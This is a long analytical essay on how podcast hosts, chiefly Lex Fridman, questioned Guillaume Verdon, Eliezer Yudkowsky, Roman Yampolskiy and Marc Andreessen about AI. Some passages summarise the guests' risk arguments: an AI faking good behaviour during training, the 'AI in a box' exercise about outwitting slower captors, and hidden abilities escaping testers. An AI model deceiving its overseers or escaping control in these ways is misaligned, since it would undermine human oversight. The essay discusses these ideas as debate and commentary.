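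Physicists disagree about how much to conclude from such examples. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derived England's relation in another way and found serious physical ideas behind it. One consequence, it says, is that a replicator which gives off more heat has "the potential to grow faster". *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that even this kind of link isn't universal. When a replicator decays, it usually turns into waste, not back into its original ingredients. Its decay is then a separate process from its growth, so the heat released by one doesn't determine the rate of the other.

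### Where "exponentially more likely" comes from

The inequality compares a process with its own reversal, but Verdon compares one possible future with another. To support that comparison, he needs a later paper by England, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", which the e/acc manifesto cites. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, works through the paper's mathematics.

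A simplified case shows what is right in Verdon's claim and what he leaves out. Suppose a system can move from its present arrangement to B, releasing 20 units of heat, or to C, releasing 15. If B and C are equally likely to revert to the present arrangement, the system is about 150 times (e⁵) more likely to move to B than to C, which is the exponential advantage he describes. Now suppose a high barrier between B and the present arrangement makes B about 3,000 times (e⁸) less likely than C to revert. The same barrier makes B hard to reach, so the system is about 20 times more likely to move to C, although C releases less heat.

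Burning paper, for example, releases a lot of heat and is practically impossible to reverse, but a letter can lie in a drawer for centuries because nothing sets it on fire.

So heat gives an advantage only if everything else is equal, and nobody can check that for a complicated system. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017) reports that irreversibility is hard even to estimate in systems with many parts, because the calculation involves extremely rare events. The review also reports that the theory closely predicted the fluctuations in a model of particles assembling themselves in two dimensions. Verdon offered Fridman no calculation for civilization, which is a much harder case.

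England had himself warned in 2015, in a passage that a commenter quotes beneath *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy may lose its ability to absorb more. Sometimes the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards" rather than a goblet resonating with its surroundings. He concluded that we can't generally assume that dissipation will keep rising, but the third step of Verdon's argument depends on a very similar assumption.

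England's theory also doesn't cover the universe as a whole. It describes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside drives it, as sunlight drives the Earth, and the universe has nothing outside it. The LessWrong essay adds that if the universe did favour whatever makes the most entropy, life would hardly matter, because black holes make so much more. It estimates that if a civilization using all the energy of the Milky Way prevented two small black holes from merging, it would cancel over three trillion years of its own entropy production. That estimate looks about ten times too high given standard figures for the galaxy's brightness, but the conclusion still clearly holds after the correction.

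### What England has said about uses of his work

England doesn't appear to have commented publicly on e/acc, but he has objected to other people drawing large conclusions from his physics. In 2017 the novelist Dan Brown made him a character in *Origin*, without telling him until a month before publication. England discussed this three years later with the physicist Sean Carroll, in Mindscape's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*. England, who is also an ordained rabbi, said he knew that some people would treat a physical account of life as the final blow to the Bible. He wanted to go on record so that nobody would use his work to promote views he didn't share.

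His concern was religion, and the interview predates e/acc by two years, so it is not a verdict on Verdon. But he also told Carroll that if you throw a cat off a tower, how fast it hits the ground is a question for physics, while whether it is alive afterwards is a question for biology. A physicist's basic measurements don't distinguish a frog from a table. People have to bring in the category "alive" themselves and then translate it into physical terms. If they have to add that much to physics to identify life, they will have to add at least as much to identify a good life.

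### From likely to good

None of the quantities in England's inequality measures welfare. A forest fire is highly irreversible and can release in a day the energy that trees took decades to store, yet people still try to put it out. Thermodynamics might at most support the word "grander" in Verdon's phrase "better and grander", while "better" is his own addition.

Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what ought to happen. The LessWrong essay mentions infant death, which was normal for most of human history, though nobody thinks that was a reason not to prevent it.

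When Fridman asked about the "tyranny of an equation" (2:30:42), Verdon answered that e/acc makes only a statistical statement about the future, so our path isn't fixed. He then compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it.

The two halves of this answer conflict. If growth is as unavoidable as falling, it doesn't need a movement to promote it, and safety advocates can do no harm by asking for a pause. But if people can slow it down, they have a choice, and Verdon needs to give them a reason to choose growth. Gravity doesn't settle such choices anyway, since engineers obey it both when they build aeroplanes and when they demolish chimneys.

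The best defence is to treat the physics as practical advice. Most people want something of theirs to last, such as their family, culture or ideas. Groups that stagnate often lose out to groups that grow. So people who care about the distant future should belong to something that grows, just as people who want a bridge to stand should take account of gravity. Verdon comes close to this when he says that the options are "to grow or die" (49:37). This version avoids Hume's objection because the value comes from people's own wishes. And because a statistical tendency allows exceptions, it makes sense to campaign to keep our civilization from being one.

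This position is reasonable, but it gives up the original's attractive promise that physics makes our future better, because we might be the exception. It also needs evidence that growing as fast as possible helps things last. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years on tiny amounts of energy, while algae that multiply quickly in a lake often use up what they need and die off together. And whatever lasts may not be us, which is Hendrycks's worry about selection among AIs.

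### Energy as a score

Verdon contrasts e/acc with effective altruism, which he describes as trying to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He thinks this goal leads to absurd results, such as worrying about the pain of farmed shrimp or scrolling TikTok forever. He prefers to measure the progress of civilization by energy, which he calls an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed" (2:29:54). He considers GDP a worse measure because the value of money changes.

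The scale he has in mind comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. A Type I civilization produces as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, which is about 9,000 times what people use now. Type II uses the whole output of the Sun, and Type III uses that of a galaxy.

This view has some merit. Energy is easier to measure than happiness, and countries where people use very little of it are nearly all poor. Refrigerators, hospitals and clean water need power. But the connection between energy use and well-being weakens once people have enough energy. Americans use roughly twice as much energy per person as Germans but die younger on average.

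Verdon is right that a joule is a joule, but a quantity that is hard to miscount can still be very easy to game. A government could raise its score by running electric heaters in an empty desert, or by banning LED bulbs, which give the same light as filament bulbs for about a sixth of the electricity. One commenter on the LessWrong essay compares e/acc to a manager who judges programmers by how many lines of code they write. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that lines of code should be counted as spent, not produced.

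Verdon could reply that people will use whatever energy they save to do something else, so efficiency raises total energy use in the end. That often happens, but he doesn't consistently judge things by total energy use. On Manifold in 2026, he said that he had founded Extropic to make AI far more energy-efficient, and he marvelled that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts. He guessed that Claude Mythos, a leading AI model, needs a cluster drawing about a megawatt. That is 50,000 times as much power as the brain uses, but he thought the comparison reflected well on the brain. He seems to care about what people get for the energy, and judging that requires some idea of what is worth getting.

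Thermodynamics also limits growth in ways he didn't mention to Fridman. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If reactors on the ground produced as much power as a Type I civilization needs, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Growth on that scale would have to happen mostly in space or run on sunlight that already reaches the Earth.

### What Fridman asked, and what he could have asked

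At 12:21, Fridman summarised the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy increases overall, and asked for help understanding why Verdon found it intuitive that pockets of complexity should appear. Verdon replied with the rock and England's theory, then went on to pessimism, hyperstition and the better future that he said physics predicts. Fridman said there were many interesting things in this answer. He picked out the ideas about representing nature and about hyperstition, but did not address "exponentially more likely" or "better".

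Fridman had another chance to ask about this at 1:49:43, when Verdon called the thermodynamic process good and named this "the core thesis" of e/acc. But Verdon kept talking and ended with Vitalik Buterin's rival version of the movement, so Fridman asked about that instead.

Fridman's real challenge came two and a half hours in, when he asked about the "tyranny of an equation". He said that he becomes sceptical when someone tries to reduce all of human experience to an equation, and he asked whether people should be humbler about what they optimize. After Verdon's reply about gravity, he tried again (2:32:04), saying that even physics is open to interpretation where there is uncertainty, and that people use stories about doing good to fool others into doing bad. Fridman therefore did press Verdon on the thesis, but his second attempt was vaguer than the first, and he ended by saying that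 we should be sceptical of all movements. Verdon could simply agree ("So we invite skepticism"), and the gravity comparison was never examined.

A host would have needed some physics to ask about barriers and reverse probabilities, and few listeners would have followed the answer. Fridman could have asked more damaging questions that require no physics, such as who the future would be better for, why an unavoidable process needs supporters, or whether a country that wastes electricity is making progress. About a minute before Verdon praised energy as a measure, Fridman had remarked that any attempt to optimize can go wrong (2:28:23), but he was talking about effective altruism.

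Interviewers who know the physics don't always ask these questions either. On Manifold, Steve Hsu, a physicist, explained the energy criterion by imagining aliens who visit the solar system and are impressed that its inhabitants capture half the Sun's output. He noted that this is "quite a different goal" from the happiness of apes, meaning humans, and asked Verdon whether he had described e/acc fairly. Verdon said he had, and Hsu didn't ask why anyone should adopt the aliens' standard.

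### The 2026 version: prediction and persistence

By then Verdon had changed the argument, relying less on England and more on Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist. Friston's theory is that anything that keeps itself going, from a cell to a person, must behave as if it were predicting its surroundings and avoiding surprises. It can avoid surprises by improving its predictions or by acting on the world until they come true. For example, a person who expects to be warm may put on a coat.

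Verdon argues that as a system's environment becomes more complex, the system has to become smarter or something unexpected will destroy it. He says becoming smarter also helps it capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work), which it burns to survive and grow. He ties this process to the second law of thermodynamics and calls progress "inevitable". He also said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's lab.

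The term "free energy" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In Friston's theory it is a statistical quantity, roughly a ceiling on how surprised a system is, and organisms keep it low. The free energy in food and sunlight is a physical resource that organisms try to get more of, though the mathematics is similar. Verdon first says that prediction and energy capture are correlated, which is plausible for animals that hunt. Later he makes the stronger claim that, by the laws of thermodynamics, whatever maximizes its persistence also maximizes the free energy it gathers. He gives no derivation there, and a correlation wouldn't establish the claim.

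In other ways the new version is better. The forest fire is no longer a counterexample, because it soon burns itself out. Verdon also has a new argument against measuring good by pleasure and pain. He calls them noisy estimates of how likely we are to persist, since pain is a sign that we may die, and he asks why we shouldn't aim at persistence directly.

Pain matters even when it no longer serves as a warning, which is why doctors treat the pain of people who are certain to die within days. Persistence also doesn't require much energy use, since a granite boulder outlasts any empire while capturing almost no energy. Verdon treats persistence and energy use as a single goal, so he gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

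He doesn't accept persistence as the final standard himself. Earlier in the same interview, he described a world government that uses a single AI to control everyone's opinions. He argued that such a society would stagnate and might be destroyed by an asteroid, which is an objection about survival. But he also said it would be "no way to live", and that he would rather die than let it happen.

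## The same host with safety advocates

Fridman let Verdon misdescribe an executive order, and he never asked how weak regulation might help Verdon's company. He may treat every guest this way, or he may have gone easy on him because he shares Verdon's optimism. His interviews with two safety advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, help to separate these explanations. If he is just as gentle with them, he probably treats every guest this way.

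At the start of the Yampolskiy interview, Fridman says that he is excited about the future and believes it will be good (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, 1:46). He adds that people must not ignore the risks on the way.

### Yudkowsky, March 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades. His interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast came out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and runs for well over three hours.

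His main claim is that humanity gets only one try. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first failure with an AI that can escape human control might kill everyone. People may not learn what they need to know from weaker systems, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to fake good behaviour. Fridman pressed him on this, asking whether research on weaker systems would still help and whether there might be several thresholds, each giving some warning.

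He also hoped that AI could help with the research. Yudkowsky replied that people train these models by rewarding answers they approve of, so a model learns to produce whatever earns approval. That does no harm when answers are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply together. But experts disagree about which safety proposals would work, so their approval is a poor guide.

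This objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out help from AI, because many proposals include code, proofs or experiments that people can check piece by piece. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's belief that humans could solve the problem if they had enough time, since they would still have to judge each other's proposals. His best defence is that human colleagues seldom try to fool one another, whereas a capable AI might.

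Yudkowsky also claims that an AI trained on human writing needn't be anything like a human inside. Around 2:49:50, Fridman pointed out how much human material goes into these models, and Yudkowsky called the text a mere shadow of humanity. Fridman asked whether it might be a "Jungian shadow", one that reveals what people keep hidden, and then whether the words themselves have something deeply human in them. Yudkowsky granted that aliens could learn a lot about people from the text, but denied that a system trained to predict the next word would therefore become a person. He is right about that, since a chess program and a grandmaster can choose the same move for different reasons. But this leaves open how alien the AI would be, so Fridman was reasonable to keep asking.

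The third dispute, which also counts as a pressed claim, was over open-source AI. According to Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an automatic summary of the episode, Fridman asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-4 for anyone to use and modify. When Yudkowsky firmly said no, Fridman asked whether openness might at least help safety researchers. Yudkowsky thought the danger of speeding up AI development outweighed any such benefit.

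One long exchange doesn't fit the three grades. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being shut in a box on a planet of much slower aliens, with access to their internet and a wish to change their world. He wanted Fridman to feel what it would be like to have a large advantage in speed and intelligence, and so to see how badly the aliens' precautions might fail. Fridman struggled with the exercise and kept changing the subject, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back. Fridman's interruptions made the argument harder to present, and a listener could easily mistake them for scepticism, but he didn't really dispute it.

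Yudkowsky also conceded a point that helps Fridman's side. He had expected general intelligence to need further discoveries, as the earlier jump to today's kind of model did. But GPT-4 seemed to use much the same design as its predecessors with far more computing power, and its status was ambiguous, "maybe just barely a general intelligence". He said this wasn't quite what he had expected. It is some evidence that AI improves by degrees, which became Fridman's main argument against the next safety advocate he interviewed.

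### Yampolskiy, June 2024

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Fridman says in his introduction that engineers who build AI mostly put p(doom) between 1% and 20%, and that Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99% "and many more nines".

Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. He says researchers can make software more reliable by spending more on checking it, but can never make it 100% reliable. He asks listeners to imagine an AI that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years (1:09:56). That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each carries the same independent risk, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% would require a failure rate below about 3 in 10²¹ per decision.

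Nobody can promise that. But the calculation predicts disaster only if a single mistake can cause one. Fridman had already pointed this out at 4:21, when he called it a "big leap" from an AI doing something unintended to an AI killing billions. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's abilities. That is a good reason to expect worse accidents, though even a very powerful system could make many mistakes that people survive. Fridman came back to the point at 19:28, when he asked whether people could foresee attacks and defend against them, and at 1:17:50, when he said it felt like an engineering problem and he didn't understand "why we're screwed".

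The host had asked Verdon for a number and been refused. This time he got one, and he pressed the claim but never asked where the 99.99% came from. It doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect safety. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand for a century, but most do.

Fridman was most persistent about warning signs. Yampolskiy supposed that a model might become superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run and already be dangerous by the time anyone tested it (40:17). Fridman objected three times in two minutes that progress looked gradual enough for people to see trouble coming. A few minutes later he asked whether a system's hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude greater than the ones we can see (46:51). Yampolskiy compared AI to savants, who may be able to multiply 20-digit numbers without anyone knowing to ask. The comparison shows that testers can miss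 a skill, but not that they could miss something as large as the ability to escape human control. Fridman moved on to the history of technology panics.

Fridman drew on the Pessimist Archive, Louis Anslow's collection of old fears about new inventions, to ask why AGI should be different (48:00). Yampolskiy said that earlier inventions were tools, whereas an agent makes its own decisions, like a pit bull that decides to bite. Fridman replied that companies weren't investing in AI with that sort of agency, that much of their talk about superintelligence was marketing, and that GPT-4 had no agency. Yampolskiy answered, "Not yet." Fridman raised the point again at 1:22:33 and 1:39:08. His point has held up poorly, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, although he also had in mind something more extreme, a system that could deceive everybody about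 its plans.

Yampolskiy's fourth claim was that small disasters won't make people careful, because they act like vaccines (35:34). After an accident kills 12 people, he argued, the public notices that everyone else is still alive and carries on. Fridman thought that how people died would matter, and that a clear case of AI murdering someone would change minds. He later argued that regulators and engineers would step in once they had real damage to study (52:57). The vaccine theory can't be a general rule. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had no proven death toll, yet it helped to stall the American nuclear industry for decades, which is the kind of overreaction e/acc complains about.

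Fridman also questioned some of Yampolskiy's facts, which he rarely did with Verdon. When Yampolskiy said that prediction markets put AGI in 2026, Fridman asked how they defined it and what they had predicted about self-driving cars (1:38:16). He was right to ask about the definition, because forecasters gave later dates for more demanding versions of AGI. When Yampolskiy imagined someone inventing a car that "kills 100,000 Americans every year", Fridman spoke of 30,000 or 40,000 deaths, which is close to the true figure.

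Fridman left other statements unchallenged. When Yampolskiy said that whenever a more advanced civilization visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide, "Every single time" (1:43:23), Fridman answered with a joke about Genghis Khan. Japan is an obvious counterexample, since American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s and it had become an industrial power by the early 20th century.

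Fridman also missed an admission that Verdon would have seized on. Yampolskiy called much AI regulation "security theater" that nobody can enforce, but said he strongly supported it because any red tape slows development and moves money "from compute towards lawyers" (1:29:31). Accelerationists suspect safety advocates of this motive. Fridman could have asked whether it is honest to back rules just to slow development, but he asked about the hopeful path instead.

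### Arguing both sides

Fridman pressed all seven of the graded claims by Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Of Verdon's six main claims about AI risk, he pressed three and made a single challenge to the others. Most of this gap may come from differences in time rather than sympathy for Verdon. Fridman and Yampolskiy discuss AI and its dangers for about 103 minutes before they turn to whether we live in a simulation. Fridman spent under 20 minutes asking Verdon whether AI itself might kill or rule people, so he had far fewer chances to return to a claim.

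On several subjects, Fridman's arguments to Yampolskiy were roughly the opposite of those he had made to Verdon six months earlier.

| Subject | Fridman to Verdon | Fridman to Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Will markets make AI safe? | Markets suffer from poor information and bad faith | Tech companies should want to build safe systems (1:21:25) |
| Is AI like nuclear weapons? | AGI might be just as hard for outsiders to build | Current AI is not comparable (33:51) |
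| Who might become a tyrant? | Perhaps the AGI itself | He is "more afraid of humans than AI systems" (2:08:41) |
| Whose arguments did he borrow? | Hendrycks, Bengio and Hinton | The Pessimist Archive and Yann LeCun |

LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that people design AI and so control what it becomes, and that open research is the best way to find its faults. Fridman asked Yampolskiy to argue for LeCun's position and then against it (30:14). Yampolskiy refused to argue for it, saying that LeCun was wrong in too many ways to remember. Fridman then defended LeCun's position himself.

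Fridman told Yampolskiy that "a lot of" his disagreements were "just playing Devil's Advocate" (1:01:34), which fits the reversals. But some of the disagreements were clearly his own. He told Yampolskiy that he believed AGI was still far away (1:42:11), and he said he feared humans more, a view very close to Verdon's. So he probably found objections to Yampolskiy easier to think of and more natural to repeat.

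The host was just as lenient about these guests' financial interests. He introduced Yampolskiy as the author of a new book on uncontrollable AI but never asked whether alarm helps to sell it. A professor's royalties are a much smaller stake than a founder's company, but he didn't raise the possible conflict of interest in either case. He was equally polite at the end, thanking Yampolskiy for "that really important work".

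Fridman also raised some of e/acc's ideas with Yampolskiy, without mentioning Verdon. He asked whether AI could help humans climb the Kardashev scale, the measure of energy use that Verdon favours, and Yampolskiy said yes, if people can control it (2:06:13). He also asked about merging with AI, which Verdon had offered as the alternative to being replaced. When Yampolskiy said the human half would add less and less until the system cut it out as a bottleneck, Fridman pointed out that people still have an appendix.

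It seems most likely that Fridman is polite to everyone and takes the other side by habit, but argues with a little more conviction against pessimists. He challenged both camps, so the simplest accusation, that he challenges only one, is wrong. Three interviews are too few to show how much each tendency contributes, and they differed in other ways. Yampolskiy's position is extreme even among safety advocates, and any host might push back against a prediction of near-certain extinction. Fridman also had more practice by 2024, after interviewing Yudkowsky, Verdon and (in June 2023) Andreessen. A better test would use dozens of episodes and have people grade the exchanges without knowing which guest was speaking.

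### Access and pressure

During their argument about open source, Fridman defended his habit of "steelmanning" opponents, which means stating the strongest version of their view. Yudkowsky objected that he wanted people to understand what he had actually said, not improve his position or interpret it charitably. Fridman replied that he meant something like empathy, where he restates a person's view on the assumption that the person is intelligent and has thought about it honestly.

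This works well for drawing out a guest's ideas, and Verdon's physics would have been hard to follow with a hostile host. But Yudkowsky's complaint still applies, perhaps more to Verdon's interview than to his own. A charitable host can argue for a guest without noticing, and Fridman's summary of Verdon's vague answer about safety credited Verdon with a better position than the one he had expressed.

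Business Insider's 2023 profile of Fridman was much more critical, portraying his podcast as a comfortable place for powerful people in technology to talk at length without facing the questions a reporter would ask. The Yampolskiy interview does little to rebut this criticism, because Yampolskiy, a professor who wrote a bleak book, isn't powerful, and Fridman risks little by arguing with him.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and considers it a grave danger, was more favourable after Fridman's second interview with Sam Altman, in March 2024. Mowshowitz found the questions harder than he had expected, and thought Fridman might be close to the best an interviewer with his skills can do while still getting guests. Altman can choose almost any interviewer, so one he expects to cross-examine him may not get to question him at all.

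That defence applies better to Altman than to Verdon. Verdon had a company to promote and the *Forbes* article to answer, so he was unlikely to turn down one of the biggest technology podcasts because its host might ask about Extropic. But Fridman may have been thinking of later guests, since executives can watch how he treated the last one before deciding whether to come.

But keeping guests happy can't explain why the host let factual errors pass. When the host used a lower figure for road deaths, Yampolskiy didn't take offence, and they went on talking for another hour and a half. The host could have corrected Verdon about the GPU rule just as politely if he had read the executive order beforehand.

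## Marc Andreessen's interviews of 2023: one argument, several hosts

Marc Andreessen's interviews of 2023 have one guest and several hosts, unlike Fridman's interviews with three very different guests, Verdon, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. On June 6 of that year a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Over the next few months he defended it to Fridman, Ben Thompson, Sam Harris, Jordan Harbinger and Andrew Huberman, and on his firm's own show in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). His argument hardly changed, so the differences between these conversations come mostly from the hosts.

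### The essay

Andreessen told Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He calls developing AI "a moral obligation" and expects it to give every child a tutor and every scientist a tireless partner. He then addresses the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with it.

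He answers the first fear by arguing that animals fight to survive because they evolved to do so over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI "doesn't have goals" and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

This conflates lacking evolved drives with being unable to pursue a goal. The point about evolution is a good reason not to assume that an AI would crave power or hate its rivals, as an animal might. But something can pursue a goal without being alive, as a heat-seeking missile does when it changes course to follow its target. Safety advocates worry about AI systems that pursue the wrong result in this sense.

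He also calls the fear of AI a moral panic. Fortune (2023) highlighted his claims that the panic is "irrational" and that "thought police" are trying to hold AI back. His evidence includes the Pessimists Archive, which Fridman later cited against Yampolskiy. The archive collects false alarms, so it can't show how often alarms are false. It leaves out dangers that people feared too little, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. Andreessen concedes in the essay that a moral panic can form around a real problem.

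His last main claim is that the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it. This fits well with his first claim, because who controls AI matters most if it is only a tool. It fits less well with his wish to let open-source AI spread freely, because Chinese developers can also use whatever American companies give away. He could answer that openness speeds up research at home more than it helps rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model close to the best American ones, and Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had nearly caught up while publishing its methods, which lends some support to his view of openness. It also suggests that a lead over China may not last long enough to justify much added risk.

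### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen takes his theory of who wants AI regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle. Parts of the American South banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it in public.

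In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would profit if licensing kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want, as he thinks they usually do. He also says that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to criticize AI.

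Some evidence from 2023 supports this. Three weeks before the essay came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That may also be self-interest, but it isn't the kind Andreessen described, in which a company wants licensing because it keeps out competitors.

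Yandle's theory explains why a law passes, but not whether the law is good. Closing the shops on Sunday may or may not have reduced drunkenness, regardless of who profited from it. The theory also applies equally to opponents of regulation, who include sincere libertarians and investors with AI companies to protect. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its own AI models and had a lot to lose from restrictions on doing so.

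Andreessen applies the theory only to his critics, and his categories cover every possible critic. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Greed doesn't easily explain that, so he would count as a Baptist. But Andreessen questions the Baptists' motives too, suggesting that some enjoy the importance of having built something terrible and that others belong to something like a cult. He justifies this by saying that their position is unscientific because they can't name a test that would prove them wrong, but his theory of their motives has no such test either.

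Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* makes a related complaint, that Andreessen psychoanalyses worried people instead of answering them. It adds that his only argument on the issue itself is the sentence about AI having no goals. That is slightly unfair, because he also gives the argument from evolution. But Point Nine is a venture capital firm, and technology investors are not obvious Baptists, nor are they likely to profit from shutting out start-ups.

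### How long the hosts spent on danger

Andreessen also discounts experts who fear AI because he thinks scientists have a poor record of moral judgement about technology. He calls that record "catastrophically bad" at the start of his interview with Fridman, according to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, an automatic summary of the episode. He made the same point to Harris, using nuclear scientists as his examples.

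Brilliant people gave some terrible advice about nuclear weapons. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty that followed in 1987 is one of the great successes of environmental policy. Andreessen is also a technologist judging how people should use a technology, so a general rule against listening to such people would apply to him too.

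The outline of the three-hour-plus interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists half an hour on the dangers of AI (1:38:20 to 2:08:40) and about four minutes on China (2:42:05 to 2:46:17). China may have come up at other times, since outlines list only the main subjects. Still, Andreessen seems to have spent far longer on a danger he considers imaginary than on the one he considers the greatest. Fridman probably chose this emphasis as much as Andreessen did, and it was a reasonable choice for a host who wanted to hear the disputed part of the essay defended.

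Andrew Huberman, a Stanford neuroscientist whose show is mostly about health, divided the time very differently. In the outline for Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, the benefits of AI take up more than 12 minutes (1:46:46 to 1:59:19) and concerns about it take up just over five (2:12:40 to 2:18:00). A later discussion of marketing, moral panic and new technology lasts ten minutes.

The order of the topics may have mattered more than the time spent on each. Huberman and Andreessen spent the 13 minutes before they discussed concerns about AI on gene editing, nuclear power and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should show a new technology to be safe before they use it. Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example of the harm this principle can do. When countries stopped building reactors, they mostly burned coal and gas instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more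 people than reactor accidents have. Someone who has just heard that story is likely to think of caution as deadly when the conversation turns to AI.

The outline of the Fridman interview puts nuclear energy after the dangers of AI, so the same example becomes a reply to fears the audience has already heard. It doesn't settle the question about AI in either position, because even the worst reactor accident damages one region, while safety advocates worry about a failure that wouldn't be confined to one.

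### Thompson and the problem of self-interest

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about the business of technology. In his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI. He said he had tried to push Andreessen to develop some of his arguments, but that these efforts "may not be fully satisfactory to some of you". He also disclosed that Andreessen's one condition was that the interview not cover partisan politics, which Thompson avoids anyway.

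Thompson also brought up financial interests, which Fridman never did with Verdon. He said he mostly avoids interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that this was bigotry and that Thompson's other guests did the same. He then said his firm is a regulated investment adviser and that he tries not to mention particular companies. Thompson said "That's good" and asked how Andreessen had become a public intellectual.

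Andreessen's answer deals with only a small part of the problem. An investor may mislead people about a company by praising it, but one with stakes in dozens of AI companies also gains from light regulation of them all, without naming any. He was franker a few minutes later, when he said that people who run companies or sit on their boards face consequences for what they say, so he waits until what he has to say is "palatable for the people who rely on me". He was drawing a contrast with commentators who have no responsibilities and can be as inflammatory as they like, but his remark also means that he holds some opinions back when they would hurt his companies. Under his own theory, listeners should want to know which opinions those are, but Thompson didn't ask.

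Thompson pushed hardest on business strategy, his own subject, with a single well-informed challenge. Andreessen had argued in 2011 that software companies would take over industry after industry, with Amazon as a leading example. Thompson pointed out that Amazon's real protection from competitors is now its warehouses and delivery network, which cost billions to build. Andreessen replied that carmakers had told him the same thing about steel and glass, and that Tesla was now worth more than the rest of them combined.

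On Covid, where the two men agreed, Thompson left much weaker claims unchallenged. Andreessen said that airborne viruses can generally pass through an N95 mask and that masking, like most other precautions, was "a total waste of time". An N95 filter must stop at least 95% of airborne particles of the hardest size to catch. Andreessen was right that a loose mask leaks, and studies of telling the whole public to wear masks have had mixed results, but neither fact means the virus goes through the filter. Thompson replied that shops still had stickers on the floor asking people to stand apart. He had said earlier that the pandemic had changed how he saw many things, and like most people, he was slow to check a claim that matched his own frustration.

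Andreessen found a more sympathetic host than Thompson that year in the interviewer for Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. The host wrote that he had yet to find a sentence or even a word he disagreed with in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a longer statement of the same outlook that Andreessen published in October 2023.

### Harbinger and the chess computer

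The Jordan Harbinger Show covers subjects ranging from spies to personal advice. Harbinger told listeners in advance that Andreessen would explain why AI "probably won't actually try to kill us all". He then opened by asking whether it will, and apologized for starting with the question a bad journalist would ask (2:44).

Andreessen answered that people first talked about "AI safety", meaning protection from killer robots, and that the term "AI alignment" later replaced it. After Donald Trump won in 2016 and many people blamed social media, he said, alignment came to mean making AI give politically approved answers. By his account, the people who feared extinction found that campaigners for censorship had hijacked their movement.

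This is partly true. Companies use the word "alignment" for rules about what a chatbot may say, and some safety advocates dislike that so much that they jokingly call their own cause "AI-not-kill-everyone-ism". But people worried about extinction chose the word themselves. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a research agenda on aligning superintelligence with human interests in 2014, two years before the election. Harbinger's page links to MIRI's work among the episode's resources. Harbinger accepted Andreessen's account and called the censorship "scary".

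Harbinger then brought up an example from Sam Harris (5:59). A chess computer can beat Garry Kasparov on his best day, ten times out of ten, so if the fate of humanity depended on beating it, humanity would lose. The example is meant to show that people can't count on outwitting a system that is better than they are at the relevant task, and couldn't outwit an AI that was better at everything that matters. But before Andreessen could reply, Harbinger weakened the example by saying that he knew very little about the subject and imagined it was much easier to build a machine that excels at chess than an "angry god in a box".

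Andreessen told the legend of John Henry, a railway worker who beat a steam-powered machine in a contest and then died of a heart attack. He said that people had expected machines to cause mass unemployment, but that they had created jobs instead. At the end he returned to chess and pointed out that more people play it now than before computers mastered it. He called machines "just machines" and said that people decide what to do with them.

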